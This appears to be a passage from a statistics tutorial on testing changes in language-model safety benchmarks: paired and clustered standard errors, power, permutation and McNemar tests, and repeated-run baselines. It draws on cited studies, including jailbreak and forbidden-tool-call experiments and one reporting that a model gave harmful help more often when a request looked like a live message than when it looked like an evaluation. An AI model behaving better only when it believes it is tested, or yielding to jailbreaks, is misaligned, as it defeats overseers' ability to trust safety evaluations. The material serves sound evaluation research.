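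Paired comparisons have the same weakness when few answers change. Suppose that 5 of 50 answers changed, all from compliance to refusal. The paired formula gives a fall of 10 points with a standard error of 4.2 and a p-value of 0.02. But if each changed answer was equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16, for a p-value of 0.06. (McNemar's test rests on this kind of reasoning.)

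Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the normal approximation on small benchmarks with other frequentist and Bayesian methods, and provide a Python library for the Bayesian ones. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is a standard frequentist choice for a single model's score. It contains every true rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For 0 compliances out of 50, the 95% interval has an upper limit of 7.1%. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over the true rate and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the 95% interval for the same data has an upper limit of 7.0%.

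Whether a sample is too small depends on the purpose. Wang accepts the finding but adds that, with 100 questions, the errors are substantial only in the tails of the distribution. This is somewhat reassuring for a p-value near 0.05, but much less so for one that must pass a stricter threshold because the study made many comparisons. The clustered formula relies on the number of clusters, so it needs further correction when there are only a few, even if each contains many items.

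### More answers per item

A paired difference varies from item to item for two reasons. The intervention may have changed some items more than others, and each answer is partly luck. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ again the two models' probabilities of complying with item $i$, let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true changes $q_i - p_i$ across items, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the average variance of a single answer around its own model's probability. If each model answers every item $K$ times and the analyst averages the answers,

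$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\omega^2 + \frac{v_A + v_B}{K}\Bigr)}.$$

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Averaging reduces only the second.

Measuring the two parts requires at least two answers per item from each model. The spread of repeated answers to the same item gives $v_A$ and $v_B$. The spread of the item averages overestimates $\omega^2$, because an average of $K$ answers still contains some random variation, so the analyst has to subtract $(v_A+v_B)/K$. This correction is easy to forget and can be large. With five answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, Wang found that estimates without the correction had a typical error of 70%, and that adding more questions did not fix this.

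Wang applied the method to more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and usually found more variation from output sampling than from items. On MATH500, the standard error due to items was typically less than half the standard error due to output sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that solve about half the problems can detect a difference of 11 points at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces the detectable difference to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

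The gain should be greatest for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The standard error due to items was about a sixth of that due to outputs, and averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. An original model and its safety-tuned copy are related in much the same way. However, all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the variance in refusals may divide differently between items and outputs. The division also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, outputs contributed more of the variance at temperature 0.8 and items contributed more at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

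Because the total is so stable, Wang suggests, as a rule of thumb, that in studies with one answer per item the variance of the paired difference is close to that of one model's scores, $\bar s(1-\bar s)$. In the invented example, both equal 0.1275. If the items are not clustered, a reader can use the rule to put rough error bars on a comparison when only its scores are public.

The invented table has one answer per request, so nobody can tell how its variance of 0.1275 divides. Suppose two thirds of it comes from output sampling, and the correlation of 0.3 within groups still holds. The standard errors, in points, would be:

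| Answers per request from each model | Claim about these 400 requests | Claim about requests in general, ignoring groups | Claim about requests in general, with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.79 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.03 | 2.21 |

Ten answers per request would cut the standard error by more than two thirds if the claim is about these 400 requests, and by only 15% if it is about requests in general and the analyst allows for the groups. The models produce each answer separately, so luck adds nothing to the correlation between paraphrases. That correlation comes entirely from the true changes, and averaging leaves it in place. (Wang leaves clustering out for simplicity.)

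Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness in the answers, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. If a model's probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance across items is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer to a true/false question, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4. Only adding items can then reduce the standard error. The average score can also change, because a model that complies 40% of the time at normal temperature might never comply at temperature 0.

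Averaging over many answers also makes very small effects significant. Wang imagines two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough answers, the difference is certain to become significant, but it is still only one percentage point. The standard error does not show whether a difference of that size matters.

### The smallest detectable change

Before running a study it is worth knowing how large a change it could find. A test at the 5% level reports a change when the average difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is $\delta$, the observed one falls short of it by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time. To detect the change in 80% of studies, $\delta - 0.84\,SE$ must therefore be at least $1.96\,SE$. In general,

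$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,SE \approx 2.80\,SE,$$

where $\alpha$ is the level of the test, $1-\beta$ is its power (the chance of detecting a true change of size $\delta$), and $z_p$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The smallest detectable change in the invented example is 5.0 points by the paired formula and 7.4 points by the clustered one. A true fall of 5 points would thus escape the clustered test slightly more than half the time.

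Substituting the formula for the standard error gives the number of items needed for a given $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\Bigl(\omega^2 + \frac{v_A+v_B}{K}\Bigr).$$

Miller applies this to a change of 3 points, with no random variation in the answers and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, gets 969 questions, and so advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The value of 1/9 is an error, because the example's stated assumptions, variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, give $\omega^2 = 1/12$ and 727 questions. The advice is still sensible, since real answers vary randomly and real items come in groups.

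When requests are grouped, the analyst multiplies $n$ by the design effect. The invented study would need about 880 requests, in 176 groups of five, to detect a 5-point change 80% of the time. Writing more paraphrases of the existing 80 requests would not be enough, because a correlation of 0.3 would keep the smallest detectable change above 6 points even with unlimited paraphrases. The title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) summarizes this point. For designs that do not fit the formula, an analyst can simulate the study many times and count the significant results. *evalci* has a function that does this for two models with shared item difficulty.

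### Two safety studies

Two safety studies from 2026 handled repeated and related prompts in very different ways. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether a system prompt can stop models from taking forbidden actions. The six models tested could call software tools, for instance to look up patient records, and an answer counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. One version of the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised, another encouraged tool use, and a neutral version did neither. Under the instruction to check authorisation, GPT-5.2's share of safe answers rose from 31% to 73%, and the other five models also improved.

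Each model received each of 84 different jailbreak prompts three times under each of three kinds of monitoring, which makes nine rows per prompt and about 756 for each combination of model and system prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira pooled the rows and compared system prompts with a two-proportion z-test, which is the unpaired formula with a shared variance estimate. They made 18 comparisons, so they divided the 5% threshold by 18 (the Bonferroni correction). Sixteen of the comparisons were significant at that threshold.

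The paper acknowledges that its z-test is anti-conservative, producing too many false positives, because it treats correlated runs of the same prompt as independent. The problem may be larger than the paper's description suggests. It gives the sample size as about 252 per cell, but its p-values fit the 756 in its results table. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose safe rate was 80% under the neutral prompt and 74% under the prompt encouraging tools, it reports a p-value of 0.007. The rounded rates give about 0.006 with 756 rows and 0.11 with 252. However, each model faced the same 84 prompts in every condition, and an unpaired test does not use that pairing to reduce the standard error.

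As a check, Cartagena and Teixeira kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, about 84 rows per cell, and repeated the tests for 100 such random selections. Thirteen of the sixteen comparisons stayed significant, including all six between the neutral and the safety prompt. If each cell held 84 rows, DeepSeek V3.2's rise from 21% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.016, so at least one of those six can have passed only the ordinary 5% threshold. The largest effects remain significant under any of these analyses. GPT-5.2's rise of 42 points is more than five standard errors even if nine runs of a prompt provide no more information than one.

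In the same study, Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether blocking forbidden calls made models attempt fewer of them. No model's attempt rate changed by more than 4.5 points, but the smallest detectable change was 10 to 13 points, so they rightly conclude only that they detected no deterrent effect.

Neuwinger and colleagues had far more related prompts. They expanded 500 harmful English requests from a held-out test set into about 300,000 translations, paraphrases and variants in 44 languages, and built a second benchmark in 60 languages from 200 other requests. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled source families 2,000 times, where a family is one original request and everything derived from it. On the larger set, Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 10.7% of the translated prompts, with an interval from 9.4% to 12.1%. Treating the prompts as independent would have given an interval of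 about 0.1 percentage points on either side, some twelve times narrower. The estimate from 300,000 related prompts was therefore about as precise as one from 2,000 independent prompts.

Neuwinger and colleagues mostly report intervals for a single version of a model, which is enough when the effect is large. Safety training, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers, cut Apertus-8B's compliance on the 60-language benchmark from 10.3% (8.6% to 12.3%) to 1.4% (1.0% to 1.9%). Smaller changes are harder to judge. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.7% of prompts after the first stage of training and 2.0% after the second, and the two intervals overlap. Because both versions answered the same prompts, this overlap does not show that the difference is due to chance. A paired bootstrap would draw the same families for both versions and compute the difference in each draw. Neuwinger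 and colleagues did this in another analysis and found that wrapping requests in jailbreak text raised Apertus-8B's compliance by 18.0 points (13.8 to 22.1).

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran a comparison with languages as the units. Replacing generic details in a request with local ones, such as the name of a real organisation, lowered Olmo-3.1-32B's compliance by an average of 1.6 points across 58 languages, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.7. All 58 languages use the same 200 original requests, so an unusual request affects every language at once. The interval therefore applies to other languages with the same requests and could be too narrow for new requests. An analyst who wants to generalise to both new languages and new requests has to account for clustering by language and by request. The study also used a single training seed, and a second run of the same recipe could differ by more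 than any of these intervals suggest.

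## Permutation tests on paired scores

The p-values in the previous section depend on an estimated standard error and a normal curve, which fits poorly when few answers change. A permutation test requires neither. The analyst reassigns the labels "original" and "modified" many times, recalculates the change each time, and uses the results as the null distribution. If the intervention had no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the observed change should not stand out from the recalculated ones.

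### Flipping signs

With paired scores, the analyst swaps the two labels within an item. A swap turns a paired difference of −1 into +1, and leaves a difference of 0 as it was, so swapping labels amounts to flipping signs. The test has five steps:

1. Compute the paired difference $d_i$ for every item, and the average $\bar d$.
2. Toss a fair coin for each item, and flip the sign of $d_i$ if it lands heads.
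3. Compute the average of the resulting differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of $m$ times, and let $b$ be the number of averages at least as far from zero as $\bar d$. Ties count.
5. Report $p = (1+b)/(1+m)$.

In the invented benchmark, the original model complied with item 1 and the modified model refused it. Swapping the model labels on that item still leaves it with one compliance and one refusal. Likewise, an easy request keeps its two refusals and a hard one keeps its two compliances, so every relabelled table has exactly the same mix of difficulty in both columns.

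Shuffling all 800 answers across the whole table would break the pairing. One column could receive more of the answers to hard requests by chance, which would widen the null distribution. Its standard deviation would be 2.34 points and the p-value about 0.03, nearly the same as with the unpaired formula.

### Why the false-positive rate is right

The test relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping certain labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. Here, flipping the signs of any subset of the differences must give equally likely data. The sharp null hypothesis implies this if the models produce every answer separately, because both answers to an item then come from the same distribution and are equally likely to occur in either order.

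*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives a short proof that exchangeability is enough for a permutation test to be valid. For $n$ items, there are $2^n$ patterns of signs, including the one that flips nothing. Applying pattern $h$ to the differences $d$ gives $hd$, and $T(hd)$ is the absolute value of their average. The cutoff $c(d)$ is the lowest of the $2^n$ values of $T(hd)$ that at most a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. The test reports a change if $T(d) > c(d)$.

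Suppose somebody had already flipped some of the signs. Applying all $2^n$ patterns to the flipped data would give the same list in a different order, so the cutoff would be the same: $c(hd) = c(d)$. For a pattern $h$ picked at random,

$$P\bigl(T(d) > c(d)\bigr) = P\bigl(T(hd) > c(hd)\bigr) = P\bigl(T(hd) > c(d)\bigr) \le \alpha.$$

The first step uses exchangeability, and the second uses the shared cutoff. The last step holds because a random pattern is equally likely to give any value on the list, and at most a share $\alpha$ of those values lies above the cutoff.

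The proof doesn't depend on the number of items or the shape of the distribution. $T$ can be an average, a median, or a ratio whose standard error would be tedious to derive.

The proof requires the patterns to form a mathematical group, which means that applying one after another always gives a pattern in the same collection. Some plausible shortcuts break this rule. For example, an analyst might allow only patterns that swap exactly half of the items, so that each relabelled column holds equal numbers of answers from both models, but two such swaps in a row can leave some other number of items swapped. Hemerik and Goeman repeat earlier warnings that balanced schemes of this kind produce too many false positives. In the sign-flip case, this happens because equal numbers of plus and minus signs cancel the average change out of every relabelled total, which makes the null distribution too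 narrow. The error is serious only when there are few items.

Exchangeability can also fail for reasons unrelated to the intervention. If a laboratory scored the original model's answers with an older judge, swapping two labels also swaps the judges, and a small p-value may reflect only the change of judge. Using the same random seed for all items in a column is also a problem because, as Ali found, it makes answers to different questions depend on one another.

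### McNemar's test

For yes/no scores, nobody needs to toss any coins. Flipping a zero does nothing, so the 348 requests on which the two versions agreed drop out. Each of the 52 changed answers is equally likely to end up as −1 or +1, and the number of −1s therefore follows a binomial distribution with 52 trials and probability ½. The observed number is 36. Writing $X$ for that binomial variable, the two-sided p-value is

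$$p = 2\,P(X \ge 36) = 2\sum_{k=36}^{52}\binom{52}{k}\Bigl(\frac{1}{2}\Bigr)^{52} \approx 0.008.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The older approximate form squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives $(36-16)^2/52 = 7.7$. Comparing that with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0055, which is a little too small.

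If the same 52 answers had changed on a benchmark of 4,000 requests, the p-value would be the same, but compliance would have fallen by only half a percentage point. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the changes are, so readers still need the paired difference to judge whether the drop in compliance is large enough to matter.

Because the counts are whole numbers, the test's false positive rate is usually below 5%. With 52 changed answers, the test rejects the null hypothesis when at least 34 go the same way, which happens 3.6% of the time if the null hypothesis is true. Hemerik and Goeman describe a remedy in which the analyst rejects at random, with a suitable probability, when the result is exactly on the boundary. This brings the rate to exactly 5%, but two people with the same data may then reach different conclusions.

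Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, used the exact test on a fine-tuned model. They had used puzzles to train Qwen3-8B to look for evidence against its own guesses, and tested whether it had also become better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. Both versions tried the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with up to five retries each. The share solved rose from 33% to 60%, with a p-value of 0.0386. The only counts that fit these figures are ten problems gained and two lost. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 73% to 80%, with a p-value of 0.69, which fits four problems gained and two lost.

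### Which unit to flip

In the invented example, flipping each row's sign separately treats the five paraphrases of a request as five independent pieces of evidence. The test can instead toss one coin per group and flip all five signs together, so that a group whose responses all change to refusals counts as one event.

Let $S_g$ be the sum of the differences in group $g$. When the analyst flips whole groups, the total change has variance $\sum_g S_g^2$. If changes within a group again have a correlation of 0.3, the deviations from the average change contribute $51 \times 2.2 = 112.2$, where 51 is 400 times the variance of 0.1275 per row and 2.2 is the design effect. The flips are centred on zero instead of on the observed average, which adds $80 \times 0.25^2 = 5$. The standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{117.2} = 10.8$, compared with $\sqrt{52} = 7.2$ when the analyst flips single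 rows.

| Flipped unit | Standard deviation of the total | Observed total ÷ standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 7.2 | 2.77 | 0.008 (exact) |
| Groups of five paraphrases | 10.8 | 1.85 | 0.065 (normal approximation) |

(Relabelled totals move in steps of two. A continuity correction for this raises 0.065 to about 0.08, so the exact value could be somewhat higher than the table's.)

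Both p-values are calculated correctly. Under the sharp null hypothesis, there are no true changes for the rows in a group to share, so flipping single rows is valid, and so is the p-value of 0.008. But if the intervention shifts the scores of whole groups, some up and some down, with an average change of zero over requests in general, a row-level test at the 5% level would report a change in about 19% of studies, by the normal approximation.

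The analyst must flip the unit that varies independently under the null hypothesis being tested. For a claim about requests in general, that unit is the group.

With ten answers per request from each model, an analyst can either shuffle all 20 model labels within each request or swap the two sets of ten as a whole. Shuffling individual labels is enough for a claim about these 400 requests, but a claim about requests in general requires swapping whole sets. If some requests are paraphrases of one another, the answers to all the paraphrases in a group must be swapped together.

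When it is unclear whether to flip single rows or whole groups, flipping groups is safer. If single rows are exchangeable, whole groups are too, so the test remains valid. However, flipping groups leaves fewer units, which usually makes real effects harder to detect.

For a claim about a training recipe, the unit is the training run. A study with one modified model has only one unit, so the only possible flip reverses the sign of every score difference. The flipped average is as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 1 regardless of the data.

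### Random draws and the smallest possible p-value

The 80 groups have about $10^{24}$ sign patterns, far too many to list. Analysts therefore draw a few thousand at random, and it may seem natural to estimate the p-value as $b/m$, the share of draws at least as extreme as the observed change. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this habit produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true and ties are impossible, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$, so the false-positive rate is

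$$P\Bigl(\frac{b}{m} \le \alpha\Bigr) = \frac{\lfloor m\alpha\rfloor + 1}{m+1},$$

where $\lfloor m\alpha\rfloor$ is $m\alpha$ rounded down. With 100 draws and a 5% threshold, that is 6/101, or 5.9%.

A stricter threshold makes this worse, since the false-positive rate can never fall below $1/(m+1)$. A study with 18 comparisons might use a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18, or about 0.28%. With 100 draws per test, each test would still have a false-positive rate of about 1%, over three times the threshold. In Phipson and Smyth's example, if researchers tested 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove those, because a p-value of zero is below any threshold.

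The remedy is to count the observed labelling as one of the draws, which gives

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the observed change is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ values, so the chance that at most $b$ of the others are as extreme is exactly $(1+b)/(1+m)$. Hemerik and Goeman point out that Phipson and Smyth took this argument from simulation, where each draw is a new data set. Relabelled data sets all come from the same observations, so the argument applies to them only because the relabelling patterns form a group.

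Analysts usually draw patterns independently, so the same pattern can come up twice, and the one that flips nothing can also come up. This makes the formula slightly conservative. Phipson and Smyth calculate that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when only 1,000 distinct results are possible. With ten units there are 1,024 patterns, so a computer can list them all instead of drawing at random.

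More draws also make the p-value more repeatable. If the p-value from the full list is 0.008, an analyst with 10,000 draws will usually get something between 0.006 and 0.010. More draws don't change the smallest p-value the data allow, which depends on the number of flipped units, $G$. The most extreme possible result has all $G$ units pointing the same way. Only two of the $2^G$ patterns are that extreme, the observed one and its mirror image, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^G$.

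| Units with a nonzero difference | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.000002 |

Units whose difference is zero don't count towards $G$, because flipping them has no effect. A benchmark with 100 groups of requests can't produce a significant result at the 5% level if only five groups changed. A result can pass the Bonferroni threshold for 18 comparisons only if at least ten groups changed.

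### Effects that differ between items

Rejecting exchangeability doesn't necessarily reject the weak null hypothesis that the average change is zero. How far the test supports rejecting that hypothesis depends on the scores and the units.

The simplest case is one yes/no answer per item from each model, with items drawn independently. A paired difference is then −1, 0 or +1. If its average over the population of items is zero, −1 and +1 must be equally likely, and the distribution is symmetric. Flipping signs leaves such a distribution unchanged, so McNemar's test keeps its guarantee even if the intervention makes some requests much safer and others much more dangerous. (Sudijono and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for experiments with random assignment. Here the random drawing of items takes its place.)

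For a claim about the 400 requests alone, the test is too cautious. Write $p_i$ and $q_i$ again for the original and modified models' probabilities of complying with item $i$. On a fixed item,

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i^2] = \mathrm{Var}(d_i) + (q_i - p_i)^2.$$

Sign flips build the null distribution from the squared differences $d_i^2$, but if the models answered the same requests again, the differences would vary only by $\mathrm{Var}(d_i)$. On average, $d_i^2$ exceeds this variance by the square of the true change on request $i$. In the invented example, the flips imply a standard error of 1.80 points. If two thirds of the variance comes from output sampling, as assumed earlier, the correct standard error for a claim about these requests alone is 1.46 points.

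With group totals, or with scores on a scale from 1 to 10, an average difference of zero no longer guarantees that the differences are symmetric around zero, and the sign-flip test can produce too many false positives. Suppose an intervention lowers the number of compliant responses by four in 20% of all paraphrase groups and raises it by one in the other 80%. Its average effect is zero, since $0.2 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times 1 = 0$. A benchmark with six groups drawn at random from these has a 26% chance ($0.8^6$) of including only groups in which compliance rose. The test then gives its smallest possible p-value for six units, 0.031, and the analyst wrongly reports a harmful average change. The problem shrinks as groups are added, because the total of many independent groups is close to normal whatever the distribution of each group's difference.

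Studentising the statistic makes no difference in the basic sign-flip test, although textbooks often advise it for permutation tests. It means dividing the average by its standard error, with both recalculated for every relabelling. Flipping signs leaves $\sum d_i^2$ unchanged, so the standard error depends only on the average and shrinks as the average moves away from zero. The studentised values are therefore in the same order as the plain averages and give the same p-value.

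Studentising does help if the analyst flips single rows but divides by the clustered standard error. The observed ratio in the example is $5/2.65 = 1.89$. Flipping rows breaks up the correlation within groups, so the ratios from relabelled data are roughly standard normal, and the p-value is again about 0.06. Flipping whole groups is a more direct way to get this p-value.

It matters more when the analyst permutes labels between items. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether an intervention changed answers about weapons more than answers about everything else, and shuffles the label "weapons" among the items' paired differences. Let there be $n_1$ weapons requests, whose differences have variance $v_1$, and $n_2$ other requests with variance $v_2$. The difference between the two averages has the variance on the left below, but shuffling gives approximately the one on the right:

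$$\frac{v_1}{n_1} + \frac{v_2}{n_2} \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \frac{v_1}{n_2} + \frac{v_2}{n_1}.$$

Shuffling items between two sets in effect divides each set's variance by the other set's size. This doesn't matter if the sizes or the variances are equal. But suppose half of the answers changed on 40 weapons requests and a tenth changed on 360 other requests, with gains and losses balanced in both sets. The true standard error is then 11.3 points, but the shuffled one is 6.2. A test at the 5% level would report a difference between the average changes about 28% of the time, though both true averages are zero. Dividing the difference by $\sqrt{\hat v_1/n_1 + \hat v_2/n_2}$, with the variances re-estimated after each shuffle, puts the observed and shuffled results on the same scale and brings the rate back to roughly 5%.

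### Prompts tested by permutation

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested prompts in a study of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own guess. They gave a language model three numbers that obeyed a hidden rule. The model proposed further triples, was told whether each obeyed the rule, and repeatedly guessed the rule. Two added instructions encouraged it to look for counterexamples. The first was to propose a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and the second was to guess a rule and its complement together.

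Jhaveri and colleagues had 80 games for each of eleven model configurations, six of which reasoned at length before answering. Each game with an added instruction was paired with a game that used the plain prompt, and they swapped the labels within these pairs 50,000 times. One of their measures was the number of proposals that contradicted the model's current guess divided by the number that agreed with it, over all games. They could test this ratio the same way as the success rate, without a formula for the ratio's standard error.

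Among the six reasoning configurations, success rose by 12.3 points with the opposites instruction and by 14.8 with the paired guesses. The paper reports a p-value below $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for both. This is the smallest value 50,000 draws can give, 1/50,001, and means that no relabelling drawn matched the observed gain. In the other five configurations, the opposites instruction raised success by 6.3 points ($p = 0.0033$) and the paired guesses lowered it by 6.0 ($p = 0.0065$).

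The write-up has two small errors. The paper says that adding one to both counts "yields an unbiased estimate of significance", but Phipson and Smyth show that $b/m$ is the unbiased estimate and that adding the ones biases it upwards by just enough to make the test valid. The paper also describes counting permuted differences greater than or equal to the observed one, which for a fall of 6 points would give a p-value near 1, so the actual calculation must have covered the other tail.

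The choice of unit matters more. The 80 games combine 20 starting triples with 16 hidden rules, in four sets, and every configuration played the same games. Swapping labels separately in each of the 480 pairs of games from the reasoning configurations suits a claim about these games and these models. But if an instruction helps with some kinds of rule and not others, scores on games that share a rule rise or fall together, so a test of a claim about new rules should swap the labels for all games with the same rule at once. With 16 rules as units, the p-value could still be as low as 0.00003, whereas with the four rule sets as units it could never be below 0.125. Jhaveri and colleagues released the full model outputs, so anyone could rerun the test with larger units.

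Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, chose the item as their unit from the start. They asked whether a model behaves differently when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation, as a live user's message, or as neither. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 20 items, each in two paraphrases under all three descriptions, seven times per prompt, for 840 answers. It refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation description and 47.5% under the neutral one.

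They averaged the 14 answers per item and description, then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a sign-flip test that replaces each difference with the rank of its size, to the 20 differences. Refusals rose on 12 items, fell on three and stayed level on five, and the p-value was 0.007. Counting only the directions of the changes, as McNemar's test would, gives a p-value of 0.035. The Wilcoxon test also uses the sizes of the changes, so its smaller p-value suggests that the three falls were mostly small.

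Burnat and Davidson repeated the analysis on the seven items whose two paraphrases an AI judge had rated as nearly identical. Seven items were too few for an item-level test, which could not have given a p-value below 0.016 however consistent the changes. They instead used the 98 single sets of matched answers as units and obtained a p-value of 0.001. They call this test anti-conservative because it treats repeated answers to one item as independent. It differs from the earlier test, which gave a p-value of 0.007, in both the unit and the subset of data, so the gap between the two p-values doesn't measure the effect of either. Comparing 0.007 with the p-value from a test on all 280 sets of matched answers from the full 20 items would isolate the effect of the unit.

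Their finding on harmful answers is more fragile. The model gave harmful help in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation description and 7.1% under the live one. The rate fell on six items and didn't change on the other 14, for a reported p-value of 0.024. But an exact two-sided test on six changed items can't give a p-value below 0.031. The reported figure probably comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few values. Both figures are below 0.05, but 0.031 would not be significant after a correction for even two comparisons. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item gave a p-value of 0.175. A single item accounted for 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers, so the evidence on harm comes from very few requests.

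## Repeated runs of the unchanged model

In the invented example, 52 answers changed between the original and the modified model, 36 to refusal and 16 to compliance. McNemar's test uses only these two counts. If 26 answers had changed in each direction, compliance would have stayed at 15% and no test of the average would have detected a change, even if the model had become safer on one subject and more dangerous on another.

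Counting the answers that changed after the intervention could reveal a shift in the model's behaviour. But the count needs a baseline, because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same item differently each time it is run. Researchers get this baseline by running the unchanged model twice on the same items and counting how many answers differ.

### How many answers change by luck

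Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ again be the original and modified models' probabilities of complying with item $i$. Their two answers differ with probability

$$p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i) = p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i) + (q_i-p_i)^2.$$

The terms $p_i(1-p_i)$ and $q_i(1-q_i)$ are the variances of a single answer from each model, and $(q_i-p_i)^2$ is the square of the true change. If both answers come from the original model, the true change is zero and the answers differ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$.

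Suppose, as before, that two thirds of the example's variance of 0.1275 comes from output sampling, and that the two models contribute equally. Two runs of the original model would then differ on about $400 \times 0.085 = 34$ answers. The standard deviation of that count is at most $\sqrt{34}$, or 5.8, so 52 changes would be strong evidence against the sharp null hypothesis even if half had been in each direction.

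To estimate the size of the true changes, the analyst should re-run the modified model as well, because an intervention can make answers more or less random. Subtracting the average of the two models' self-disagreement rates from the rate of disagreement between them leaves the average of $(q_i-p_i)^2$.

The average change needs no such correction, as a robotics study shows. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a program that takes over briefly when a robot arm stalls. On a hammering task the arm succeeded in 54% of episodes without help, and the correction turned 63.5% of the failures into successes. But the arm's movements are partly random, and when the researchers re-ran the same episodes without any correction, 43.2% of the failures turned into successes anyway. (They call this re-run a placebo, although it changes nothing.)

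Let $b$ be the original success rate, $\rho$ the share of failures that become successes, and $\beta$ the share of successes that become failures. The net change is $\rho(1-b) - \beta b$. For the correction, this is $0.635 \times 0.46 - 0.291 \times 0.54 = 0.135$, a gain of 13.5 points. For the plain re-run, it is $0.432 \times 0.46 - 0.368 \times 0.54 = 0$. Subtracting the re-run therefore leaves the net gain at 13.5 points but changes how that gain is explained. The correction turned about 20 percentage points more of the failures into successes than the re-run did, and about 8 points fewer of the successes into failures. On another task, the correction turned 40.7% of failures into successes, slightly fewer than the 43.3% for a re-run.

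The baseline runs should take place alongside the intervention runs. Across eleven rounds with identical code and episodes, the arm's success rate without correction varied by 14.5 points. Sheng and colleagues would have expected a range of about 9 points if the episodes were independent, and they could not explain the extra variation.

### Changed answers at temperature zero

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to check claims about self-training, in which a model is trained on its own solutions. Studies of self-training often count the problems that a model starts to solve (gains) and stops solving (losses). Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems for three rounds, and ran the same evaluations on a "frozen" copy that received no self-training. Because the frozen copy did not change, any gains or losses it showed had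 to be artefacts.

The frozen copy answered 200 problems from MATH-500 twice at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer. Nine problems went from correct to incorrect ("lost") and six from incorrect to correct ("gained"), so 7.5% of verdicts changed. Repeating the comparison twice more gave 8.0% and 4.5%. A study without a frozen copy might have reported the net loss of three problems as damage from training. The model solved one of the "lost" problems in 89.8% of 128 random attempts at both evaluations. On one "gained" problem, its success rate in random attempts fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

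Larsen had attributed such changes partly to rounding in graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues tested one way this can happen. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch's contents can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. Each sum is rounded, so a different order can change the last digits. If two next words are almost equally probable, this small change can reverse which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ. On one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged, with one reaching the correct 180 degrees and the other 120.

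In a separate run, Xu and colleagues sent the 200 problems with 64 requests in progress at once, and 16 verdicts changed between passes. When they sent one request at a time, 4 changed. Batching their own requests was therefore the main cause but not the only one. They used a hosted service, so the remaining changes may have come from batching with other customers' requests.

The baseline also depends on which items are used. Xu and colleagues built a set of 1,163 problems that the model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time in a preliminary check. On these problems, 18.9% of the frozen copy's verdicts changed at temperature 0.

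They replaced single answers with 128 random attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if at least 59% of attempts succeeded and as unsolved if fewer than 41% did. Otherwise, it kept its previous status. These limits are two standard errors either side of one half, $0.5 \pm 2\sqrt{0.25/128}$. With this rule, only nine of the 1,163 problems changed status between two evaluations of the frozen copy. Four went from unsolved to solved, and five went from solved to unsolved.

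A baseline of nine was still too low because the researchers had evaluated the trained models four times, and each evaluation gives a problem another chance to cross a limit. A baseline has to repeat the whole procedure, including the number of evaluations. Over four evaluations, the frozen copy gained a median of ten problems and lost a median of eight.

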